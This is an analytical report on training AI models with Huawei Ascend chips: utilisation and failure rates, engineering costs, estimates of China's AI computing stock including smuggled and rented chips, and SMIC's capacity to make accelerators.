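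Some of this work is also needed on Nvidia chips. Pipelines cause bubbles on any chip, and sharding was common on Nvidia clusters before Huawei's engineers adapted it. The Ascend-specific part was fitting these methods to the gap between fast and slow links. Teams haven't settled on one approach, and the SLAI T-Rex team kept its pipeline and interleaved it.

### Designing the model around the chip

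China Telecom also changed the model itself, using 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones. This made training about 10% faster with similar numbers of total and active parameters. Every layer adds some vector work, scheduling and communication, however wide it is, so a model with fewer, wider layers spends more of its training time on the matrix multiplications that the 910C does well.

Huawei had done this more systematically a year earlier for its own Pangu models. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a simulator of the older Ascend 910B that the team used to compare about 10,000 possible designs without training them. Among the best candidates, one with 61 layers was nearly 15% faster to train than an otherwise identical one with 66. When the team trained the chosen model on about 6,000 chips, one forward and backward pass took 17.2 seconds, compared with 15.5 in the simulation.

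Such choices do little harm if the wider model is just as good, which China Telecom says was the case. But they restrict developers who want to reuse a design that someone else optimised for Nvidia chips, such as DeepSeek-V4. On Ascend, the backward calculation for its sparse attention took 17% of computing time, more than any other operation, and the vector cores were calculating for less than a tenth of that time.

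Some losses appear only in large clusters. Ordinary processors in each server prepare data and hand tasks to the accelerators, and a delay in one server can hold up all the others. China Telecom managed these processors better and raised throughput by 5–10% on the full cluster, but by only 1–2% on 512 accelerators. A small test can therefore miss problems that a full-scale run would have.

### What 24.5 seconds means for each chip

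The fastest step in the table gives the useful speed of each NPU. The batch holds 16 × 262,144 tokens, or about 4.2 million, so the cluster processed about 171,000 tokens per second. With 17 billion active parameters, the rule for training compute gives:

6 × 17 × 10⁹ × 171,000 ÷ 1,024 ≈ 17 trillion FLOP per second

"NPU" probably means a die here, because China Telecom divided the work into 4 × 32 × 8 = 1,024 parts, and Sun and colleagues, who built the sharding software behind Xing 4, run one part on each die. On that reading, the useful speed is 4.5% of a die's peak of 376 trillion operations per second. If "NPU" means a package, the percentage is half that.

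Both figures are less alarming than they look because the rule doesn't count attention as useful work, and attention took up most of the chips' time on sequences of 262,144 tokens. China Telecom timed the operations in the forward calculation of one layer, which added up to 115 milliseconds. Three operations belonging to attention and its indexer took 73 milliseconds, or 64% of the total.

Many developers use a fuller formula for utilisation. The one in *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) adds a term for attention that grows in proportion to the length of the text, so it is 64 times larger at 262,144 tokens than at 4,096. The computation for Xing 4's sparse attention grows more slowly, because each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, but the indexer still has to search a longer text to find them.

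Measured throughput can be much higher on short texts. In the test with the 505-billion-parameter model, Sun and colleagues used sequences of 4,096 tokens and measured 67 trillion FLOP per second per die, four times the Xing 4 figure. Text length may not explain the whole gap, because the models and counting rules differ too. But utilisation also fell with longer texts on Nvidia hardware. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which likewise leaves attention out of its FLOP count, reports a fall from 21% to 13.7% when the developers moved to texts of 32,000 tokens.

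The difference changes estimates of how long the main Xing4.1-Preview run took. At 17 trillion FLOP per second per die, 8,192 cards would process about 0.24 trillion tokens a day, compared with more than 0.9 trillion tokens at 67 trillion FLOP per second. Developers usually do most of their pre-training on short texts and add very long ones near the end, so the higher figure is probably closer to the actual speed for most of the run.

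### Other measurements on Ascend and Nvidia chips

The table lists published utilisation figures and the useful speed they imply. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model is harder to train efficiently on any hardware, because the chips have to send tokens back and forth between experts.

| Model | Type | Chip | Utilisation | Useful speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
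|---|---|---|---|---|
| 505-billion-parameter test model | Mixture of experts | Ascend 910C | 19.1% | 67 per die |
| Pangu Ultra MoE | Mixture of experts | Ascend, about 6,000 NPUs | 30.0% | 57 per NPU, by the rule |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, post-training by SLAI | Mixture of experts | Ascend 910C | 34.2% | 120 to 130 per die |
| 7-billion-parameter test model | Dense | Ascend 910C | 48.0% | 170 per die |
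| DeepSeek-V3 | Mixture of experts | Nvidia H800 | 35%, by the rule | 343 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Dense | Nvidia H100 | 38–43% | About 400 |
| Beam | Mixture of experts | Nvidia B300 | 21% | 470 |

The percentages are less comparable than they look. Pangu Ultra MoE has 39 billion active parameters and processed 1.46 million tokens per second, which by the rule is about 57 trillion FLOP per second for each NPU. That would be 30.0% of the peak only if the peak were 190 trillion, about half that of a 910C die. Huawei probably counted attention as useful work, and it may also have divided by a lower peak speed. Sun and colleagues divide by about 353 trillion per die instead of the official 376 trillion, which raises the result from 18% to 19%.

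Useful speed is a better basis for comparison, and the Ascend results for pre-training large mixture-of-experts models are close to one another. Pangu Ultra MoE reached 57 trillion useful operations per second and the 505-billion-parameter model reached 67 trillion. LongCat-2.0 also reached 67 trillion per accelerator. This is further evidence that Meituan counted each die as an accelerator, because a package running at 67 trillion would be only half as fast as in Huawei's own test.

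A whole 910C package would deliver about 135 trillion operations per second, while DeepSeek got 343 trillion from an H800. It would therefore take about two and a half 910C packages to replace one H800, even though the H800's peak speed, which is the same as the H100's, is only 1.3 times the 910C's. Much of the difference between these two ratios probably comes from DeepSeek's use of FP8 and its unusually careful engineering. Counting chips in H100-equivalents would treat a 910C as 0.76 of an H800, but in these runs it was worth about 0.4.

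A B300, however, did 3.5 times as much useful work as a 910C package, not much more than its threefold advantage in peak speed. Like the 910C, new Nvidia chips fall well short of their peak on this kind of model. Huawei's main problem against Nvidia's recent hardware is therefore the speed of the chip itself, and better software could close only a small part of the gap.

The dense-model result shows how well Ascend chips can perform on a workload that suits them. Sun and colleagues raised utilisation on the 7-billion-parameter model from 35.7% to 48.0%, higher than Meta reported for Llama 3.1. But they used only 128 dies, while Meta used up to 16,384 H100s, and larger clusters lose more time to communication.

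Most of the Ascend figures come from Huawei or teams working with it. An improvement also looks larger when it is measured from a weak starting point, and SLAI, for example, started from a recipe that nobody had tuned for its cluster. The final values are therefore more informative than the gains.

### How often the clusters fail

When hardware fails during training, the developer loses time finding the faulty part, restarting and repeating any lost work. Public data on these failures are better for Nvidia chips than for Ascend chips. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a job on about 32,000 chips. The chips still spent 95–97% of the time on effective training. Meta's figures for Llama 3 work out at about 3.8 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, assuming eight chips per server.

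Nvidia clusters used to be far less reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Meta had to restart the training of the earlier model OPT-175B more than 105 times on 992 A100 chips. That was once every 14 hours, or about 14 restarts a day per 1,000 servers. Some of those restarts had causes other than hardware, but the improvement since then is clear enough.

China Telecom's *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) reports that core hardware in its Ascend cluster failed every four days on average, and that the longest uninterrupted run lasted 288 hours. The cluster was available more than 99% of the time each week. Faults in the optical links and memory were among the main causes of interruptions.

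Four days between interruptions means little without the size of the cluster and a definition of failure. At the per-chip interruption rate of the 32,000-chip job, an Nvidia cluster with about 870 chips would also run for four days between interruptions. Meituan has not published its failure rate, so outsiders can't yet tell whether a large 910C cluster fails more often than an Nvidia cluster of the same size.

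New hardware of any brand tends to become more reliable as its operators gain experience. *SIGMA* (2025) describes jobs on up to 2,048 accelerators of a new type. Between March and July 2025, the longest run without a failure rose from 24 to 80 hours, and the average recovery time fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes. If Ascend operators have learned at a similar pace, they lose much less time to failures in 2026 than DeepSeek did in its reported attempt to train R2.

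### Costs that developers pay once

Developers who leave Nvidia must first prove that the new system calculates correctly. Liu and colleagues describe how China Telecom and Huawei did this for TeleChat3-MoE. They compared each operator, a basic building block such as a sum or a matrix multiplication, with a more precise version on an ordinary processor. Then they trained a tiny model on a single device and compared it with the same model on other hardware. If the results matched, they added devices and parameters until a difference appeared, then traced it to its source.

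This work is slow because errors can be small and occur in unexpected places. One operator passed its forward test but failed in the backward calculation, which divides by one of the inputs. When that input was almost zero, the division magnified a harmless rounding error beyond the limit.

Developers also have to rewrite the operators that most affect speed. On Ascend, an engineer has to write one program for the accelerator and another for the host processor that schedules it, and control by hand how data moves between memories. AI coding tools are worse at writing code for Ascend than for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, because there is far less example code to train them on.

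Training on Ascend chips now takes less engineering work, partly because AI does some of it. The SLAI team built an AI agent that rewrites slow operators, tests them on the hardware and keeps the versions that are correct and faster. *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes whole training frameworks developed by AI, including versions for Ascend, although the Ascend tests used models of only about 130 million and 1 billion parameters. Choosing how to divide a model among the chips used to take days, and Liu and colleagues cut that to hours.

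Later customers can also reuse software that earlier ones built, including two tools that DeepSeek didn't have in 2025. Sun and colleagues published their sharding software, and *StrataCL*, a new library for moving data between Ascend chips, made training steps up to 1.4 times as fast in a test on a production workload.

The cost of staff time is harder to estimate. Meituan and China Telecom both had years of practice before they released their 2026 models. A newcomer could probably move faster today, but it would still need engineers who know Ascend well, who are much scarcer than CUDA engineers.

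Developers also have to repeat some of this work. New kinds of attention need new operators, as DeepSeek-V4 showed, and they will have to tune their software again for Huawei's upcoming chips. Nvidia's customers face the same task with each generation of chips, but Nvidia and a large community of outside programmers do much of it for them.

### Costs that developers pay on every run

Low utilisation is the recurring problem that has eased most. Huawei raised utilisation from 18.9% to 30.0% for Pangu Ultra MoE while moving from about 4,000 chips to 6,000, and SLAI nearly tripled its initial utilisation. Further gains are likely because communication still takes up much of the training time. In the 505-billion-parameter test, the dies spent 31% of each step waiting for data from other dies, mostly because of sending tokens to experts.

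Better software can't raise the 910C's peak speed, expand its 64 gigabytes of memory per die or add FP8 support. A developer can make up for these limits only by using more chips, and each additional chip adds communication and increases the risk of failure. A company that can buy enough accelerators can tolerate these drawbacks. They are a bigger problem for a country that can't make enough accelerators, because it needs two or three packages to do the work of one H800.

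Electricity is a small part of the cost of training on Ascend chips, even though they are less energy-efficient than Nvidia's. At 135 trillion useful FLOP per second and 1.5 kilowatts per package, a run the size of LongCat-2.0 would use about 30 gigawatt-hours. At an assumed price of 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $2.4 million, a small fraction of the price of 25,000 accelerators. Better software also reduces the electricity needed per run, because the same chips finish sooner.

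## Counting the computing power each country can use

A country with weaker chips can keep up if it has enough of them. No government publishes a full count of its country's AI chips, so researchers estimate the number from sales, customs records, court cases and company statements. Plausible estimates for China range from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide mainly because smuggling and renting leave few public records.

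### From chips sold to computing power

The count starts with chips sold. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' coverage as its sources. The next step is to convert the chips to H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a spring 2026 article from a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses Epoch AI's conversion, which compares speeds with 8-bit numbers. These are the main chips in its count of what China has acquired openly or made itself:

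| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Chips | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 0.77 | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| Ascend 910B | 0.34 | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 1.00 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 0.32 | 319,000 | 101,000 |

The number of chips is a poor guide to computing power. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何映辰, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's October data.

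A stock estimate should also subtract retired chips, but ChinaTalk doesn't deduct chips that have burnt out, and Epoch AI's national shares count everything acquired since 2022. The omission has little effect because the stock is growing so fast. If yearly additions grow 2.5-fold, chips more than three years old make up 1 ÷ 2.5³, or 6%, of everything ever bought. China's A100s and A800s, the oldest chips in the table, are a similarly small share of the chips inside the country. Smuggled chips are a bigger worry, because Nvidia won't service large clusters of them and nobody knows how many still work.

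Finally, analysts can assign each chip to a country by its location, its owner or its user. Epoch AI's October figures go by location. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* goes by owner and warns that most frontier developers don't own the chips they use. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is almost the same as the 72% located in the United States, but the two groups of chips overlap only partly, since these companies also run data centres abroad.

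Counting by user makes the largest difference for China. If ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, rents a chip in Malaysia, a count based on customs data assigns the chip to Malaysia, even though a Chinese company uses it.

### Totals and growth rates

By spring 2026, Epoch AI's estimate of all AI chips sold since 2022 had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents. Applying its national shares gives roughly 14 million in the United States and 2 million in China. The world total is uncertain. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported an estimate of just over 15 million in January, and new sales probably explain only part of the increase since then.

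ChinaTalk estimates that China can use 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1.8 million of these are in China and 1 million are in rented data centres abroad. The estimate for those in China is close to Epoch AI's figure, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because ChinaTalk took its numbers for Huawei and for lawful Nvidia sales from Epoch AI.

ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis started instead from the work that Chinese companies' chips have to do, and also reached 2.8 million. Its writer hadn't seen the first result, but said the analysis involved a lot of guesswork and warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

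China's own statistics offer another rough check. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an official total of 788 exaFLOP per second (788 × 10¹⁸) with 16-bit numbers in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaFLOP per second for the end of that year. If that figure also refers to 16-bit numbers, it equals 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the two American estimates. But known purchases don't easily explain a doubling in six months, so officials may have changed what they count.

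The US leads China in computing power by about 7 to 1 when chips are counted by location, and by 5 to 1 if rented chips count as Chinese. Using ChinaTalk's range for China, the lead could be anywhere between 3 to 1 and 8 to 1.

Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, shows up in its sales.

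The total stock of computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year Epoch AI measured. Emberson had earlier calculated a faster average of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*.

American computing power is growing faster than the world's. According to 何映辰, the United States acquired 78% of the computing power added in the first half of 2026. If the world's stock of 20 million H100-equivalents grows 2.6-fold in 2026, it will increase by 32 million, and the United States would get about 25 million of those at the same share. China would have to add 3.2 million to keep its 10% share of the world's stock.

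Older forecasts already showed China's computing power growing much more slowly than that. The research firm IDC, which Tao cites, expected it to rise from 1,037 exaFLOP per second at the end of 2025 to 2,782 in 2028, or about 39% a year.

### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk divides its estimate into four sources:

| Source | Median in H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
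|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Capacity rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

Chips designed by Huawei provide more than three quarters of the domestic computing power. Alibaba's T-Head comes second. Its 470,000 chips are slow, so they add up to only about 70,000 H100-equivalents.

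Legally bought foreign chips are the best-documented category, because the sellers are publicly traded companies that report their sales. Nearly all of these chips are Nvidia's, and AMD's account for only about 22,000 H100-equivalents.

The lawful total predates the H200 deliveries of August 2026. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. Together, those would equal tens of thousands of H100s. If Beijing also let in the 600,000 H200s stored in Hong Kong, lawful purchases would more than double.

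### How researchers estimate smuggling

Using two methods, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

For its export-side estimate, the study adds up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It discounts allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scales up the rest on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling. This gives a median of 530,000. For its China-side estimate, it multiplies the number of sellers that journalists found by a typical volume per seller, which gives 700,000.

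Two cases make up about 90% of the export-side evidence. In the larger one, US prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. Prosecutors state explicitly in the indictment that servers worth $510 million reached China, although other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's inspections accounted for about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s, but they might not be in China.

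The detection rate is even less certain. Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% possible and bases its guess partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. A single case can also change the result considerably. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro indictment.

Epoch AI's total is nearly 50% higher than ChinaTalk's. About half of the difference comes from the number of chips. The rest comes from their type, because Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s.

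### SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 gigawatts

*No Red Flags*, which SemiAnalysis published in early December 2026, gives a much larger number (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). It says that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, and that the countries where suppliers build AI hardware consistently ship far more of it than data centres outside China report having installed.

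Most of the data behind this comparison are private, but the article includes public trade statistics. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. The main reason is that Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures.

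The ratio of 75 shows that much of the trade is indirect, but the customs category includes ordinary servers, which can be lawfully traded this way. Prices are better evidence, because servers shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues conclude that at least $11 billion of AI hardware took such routes in 2026.

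In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found a smaller gap in earlier data. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion bought about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or nearly $18,000 each. At that price, $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100-equivalents, and the $3.2 billion gap in Juniewicz's data would equal about 180,000.

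Gigawatts are harder to convert because newer chips do more calculations with the same electricity. The next table applies four ratios to 1.5 gigawatts.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents per gigawatt | Result for 1.5 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| All H100s, in servers of eight that draw 10.2 kilowatts | 0.78 million | 1.2 million |
| OpenAI's mix at the end of 2025 (1.7 million on 1.9 gigawatts) | 0.89 million | 1.3 million |
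| All Blackwells, in racks of 72 that draw 145 kilowatts | 1.26 million | 1.9 million |
| World stock in January 2026 (15 million on 10 gigawatts) | 1.5 million | 2.3 million |

The second row is probably the best guide, because a stock built up since 2024 should also mix older and newer chips. It fits the other evidence too, since Epoch AI's 660,000 up to 2025 and the 620,000 implied by the 2026 trade figures add up to about 1.3 million. The match may be partly luck, because the $11 billion leaves out re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest flow.

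Their method counts chips as having reached China if they left the factory and do not appear in a known data centre elsewhere, but some may be in warehouses, in unfinished buildings or at unreported sites. The trade data do not remove this weakness. The 1.5 gigawatts would also represent much less computing power if they included the 1.5 million H20s that China bought lawfully before those chips were restricted. At an assumed 0.7 kilowatts each, the H20s would draw about a gigawatt but provide only 224,000 H100-equivalents. The article presents the 1.5 gigawatts as evidence of smuggling, so the figure presumably excludes them.

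Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and was strengthening its safeguards.

The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia denies knowingly diverting chips and has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled any. Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating. If Megaspeed is cleared, the total from documented cases in Epoch AI's study falls by about 40%, to roughly 170,000 H100-equivalents. Huang did not say how many chips were smuggled, so his statement is compatible with every estimate here.

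### Capacity rented abroad

Rented capacity is the largest of ChinaTalk's four sources of computing power and the one outsiders know least about. To estimate it, ChinaTalk started with known projects, mainly in Southeast Asia, and added an allowance for undiscovered ones. The biggest uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

Other estimates are similar. In *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), an analyst at the advisory firm Hutong Research puts overseas data centres at roughly 30% of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the November rule on remote access, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected that the total would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later.

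The agreement may be misleading, because cloud companies don't say how much they rent to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, gives only a lower limit of 670,000 H100-equivalents and an upper limit of 9 million. The upper limit assumes that Chinese companies could have rented nearly all the computing power that American laboratories had not. Rentals near that limit are very unlikely, but no public record rules out 2 or 3 million.

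ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use these chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader thought China's limits on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. The reader rightly objected that the delay hardly matters, because the chips in a training run have to be close to each other but the engineers can be on another continent. Rented chips should therefore count fully towards China's training capacity, at least until the November rule takes effect on existing contracts.

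Chinese companies can also legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. A count by location includes those chips in the US total.

### Where a 50,000-card cluster fits in

Estimating China's additions for 2026 requires combining figures for domestic production and smuggling. Huawei is expected to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents, and if it keeps its share of domestic computing power, Chinese designers including Huawei will add about 1.1 million. Another 600,000 or so may have arrived through smuggling. The total of about 1.7 million is little more than half of what China needs to hold its share of the world's computing power. China's stock would still nearly double in a year, while the American stock would grow about 2.7-fold.

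The next table compares Meituan's cluster with these totals, counting its 50,000 accelerators either as packages or, more likely, as dies.

| | 50,000 packages | 50,000 dies |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 38,000 | 19,000 |
| Share of chips in China (2 million) | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Share of China's additions in 2026 (1.7 million) | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Share of chips in the United States (14 million) | 0.26% | 0.13% |
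| Share of US additions in 2026 (25 million) | 0.15% | 0.08% |

At 25 million a year, the United States adds 38,000 H100-equivalents about every 13 hours.

The cluster looks larger when compared with single sites. If Meituan counted packages, the cluster would fill almost half of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. But Google's site at Papillion, Nebraska, already had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI's list of record holders, and the record has since doubled about every seven months.

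The H200s that reached China in 2026 have the same peak speed as the H800, and DeepSeek got 343 trillion useful operations per second from each H800. At that rate, 10,000 H200s would do 3.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, slightly more than the 3.3 × 10¹⁸ that Meituan's whole cluster achieved. Several Chinese companies reportedly received deliveries of that size, and one such delivery could replace China's best-known domestic training cluster if the buyer's engineers were as good as DeepSeek's.

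### How the balance changes with the measure

All these totals are based on peak speed. The table compares the two countries using other measures. Its third column counts only chips inside each country. For China, that column uses ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million because it lists individual chips.

| Measure | 50,000 Ascend 910C packages equal | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed | 38,000 H100s | 8 to 1 |
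| Memory bandwidth | 48,000 H100s | About 4 to 1 |
| Useful speed in training | 20,000 H800s | 6 to 1 to 10 to 1 |
| Electricity | 59,000 H100s | 2.3 to 1, for data centres of all kinds |

**Memory bandwidth** matters most when a model generates its answers. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the American limits on speed but gave it 4 terabytes per second of bandwidth, more than an H100 has. China's H20s are therefore equal to 1.8 million H100s by bandwidth, compared with 224,000 by speed, and counting by bandwidth nearly doubles the total inside China. The American total would barely change, because newer Nvidia chips have gained speed and bandwidth in similar proportions.

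China may have less than a quarter of America's capacity to serve users, which depends on memory and the links between chips as well as peak speed. Epoch AI's new Inference Performance Index takes account of all three. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak speed grew 2.6-fold. Most of the newest chips are going to the United States.

**Useful speed** allows for the losses described in the previous section. If all of China's domestic chips lose as much as the 910C, and American chips do as well as DeepSeek's H800s, the US lead grows to about 10 to 1. But the B300s that trained the Beam model were only 1.4 times as fast in practice as DeepSeek's H800s, although their peak speed is 2.3 times as high. If all American chips lost as much as those B300s, the lead would shrink to about 6 to 1. Too few training runs have been published to tell whether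 correcting for these losses widens or narrows the estimated US lead.

**Electricity** is the least suitable measure of computing power because inefficient chips use more of it for the same computation. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts total data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and more than 24 gigawatts in China at the end of 2026. Both figures include data centres for ordinary computing, and published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.

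Power figures for single sites are easier to check, because satellite images show the buildings and their equipment. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used such images to estimate that the Horinger site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware. That is 3.5 kilowatts for each of the site's 81,000 H100-equivalents, almost three times what an H100 draws in its server, though some of the capacity may still be unused. Calculating the site's computing power from its power capacity at Nvidia's efficiency would give more than 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

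Peak speed remains the most practical measure for questions about training because it is known for nearly every chip. Bandwidth also matters for estimating how many users China can serve.

### What Chinese companies say about their shortage

None of these estimates shows whether Chinese companies have enough computing power for what they want to do. The companies' own statements help answer that question, and they don't depend on a count of chips.

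MiniMax's founder said computing power was the biggest constraint on the company's M4 model. Tencent and Alibaba, which are far richer, also issued warnings as the November rule took effect. According to Kok and colleagues, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop because of reduced access to advanced computing. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. A day later, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres.

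Executives of listed companies have little reason to invent a chip shortage that could lower their share price, but they have some reason to exaggerate one, because they can use it to excuse slow progress and to argue for letting more H200s into China. Complaints about scarce chips are also common outside China, since demand exceeds supply worldwide.

Lau's remark is the most informative of the three because it links the loss of access to the development of a particular model. It suggests that even a company with Tencent's money could not easily replace rented chips with domestic ones. A Maybank analyst told Kok and colleagues that SMIC was already running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips. The analyst expected start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power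 from their larger rivals.

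## How many accelerators China can make

Waits of more than a year for the latest domestic chips suggest that Chinese factories can't make enough of them, however well the chips work in training. In the long run, production matters more to the US-China balance than the existing stock. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up about 15% of it in two years. Washington and Beijing can also stop imports and rentals at short notice, so Chinese developers can plan best around domestic production.

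Huawei designs the Ascend chips and SMIC makes most of the new dies. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to supply HBM.

### From wafer to working accelerator

A foundry prints many copies of a die on a wafer, a silicon disc 300 millimetres across. It uses lithography, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. TSMC prints the finest layers of its best chips with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). SMIC can't buy EUV machines, so it prints its finest layers in several passes on older machines that use light of a longer wavelength. Each pass takes time and can introduce errors.

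SMIC's densest process in mass production fits 113 million transistors in each square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Epoch AI. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months to go from bare wafer to finished processor, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*).

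The share of dies that work is called the yield. If defects are scattered evenly over the wafer, then:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

Larger dies have lower yields because each one is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of the dies for a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. The table applies this density, about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, to two Ascend dies. SMIC does not publish its yields, so the results are only illustrative.

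| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die (square millimetres) | 665 | 400 |
| Whole dies on a wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| H100-equivalents per wafer, at two dies per package | 5 | 13 |

The Ascend 950 is newer than the 910C but slower, with about half the peak speed of an H100 compared with three quarters for the 910C. Huawei probably chose its smaller dies to improve yield. On these assumptions, a wafer of 950 dies provides more than twice the computing power of a wafer of 910C dies.

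Finally, a packaging company joins the working dies to their memory. Some packages fail too, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% work. The whole chain gives:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

Memory sets a separate limit. A company can't finish more accelerators than it has memory for, however many dies it has.

### What SMIC's wafers allow

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, gave what they called a conservative estimate of SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below. They expected 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used 5,000 of its 60,000 wafers for the Ascend 950, a year's output would be:

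5,000 × 12 × 143 × 0.35 ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 1.2 million

That is slightly more than the 1.07 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Even if only 10% of the dies worked, SMIC would need about 16,000 wafers a month, roughly a quarter of its advanced capacity.

Patel and colleagues also concluded that SMIC would no longer be the main limit once it had expanded. They wrote that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month", but they must have meant per year, because that many wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even before defects.

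SMIC itself reports a much larger capacity, about 1.12 million wafers a month at the end of September, according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. But this figure is in eight-inch equivalents and includes all of SMIC's older processes. It equals about 500,000 of the 300-millimetre wafers used above, of which roughly 12% would be advanced.

SMIC also makes advanced wafers for other customers, mainly phone chip makers. Phone chips are smaller than Ascend dies and therefore have better yields. SMIC's factories are nearly full, so making more Ascend dies means making fewer other chips. Huawei is building its own factories to get around this. Patel and colleagues say it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024. They also cite reports that factories they believe belong to Huawei could together produce more than SMIC.

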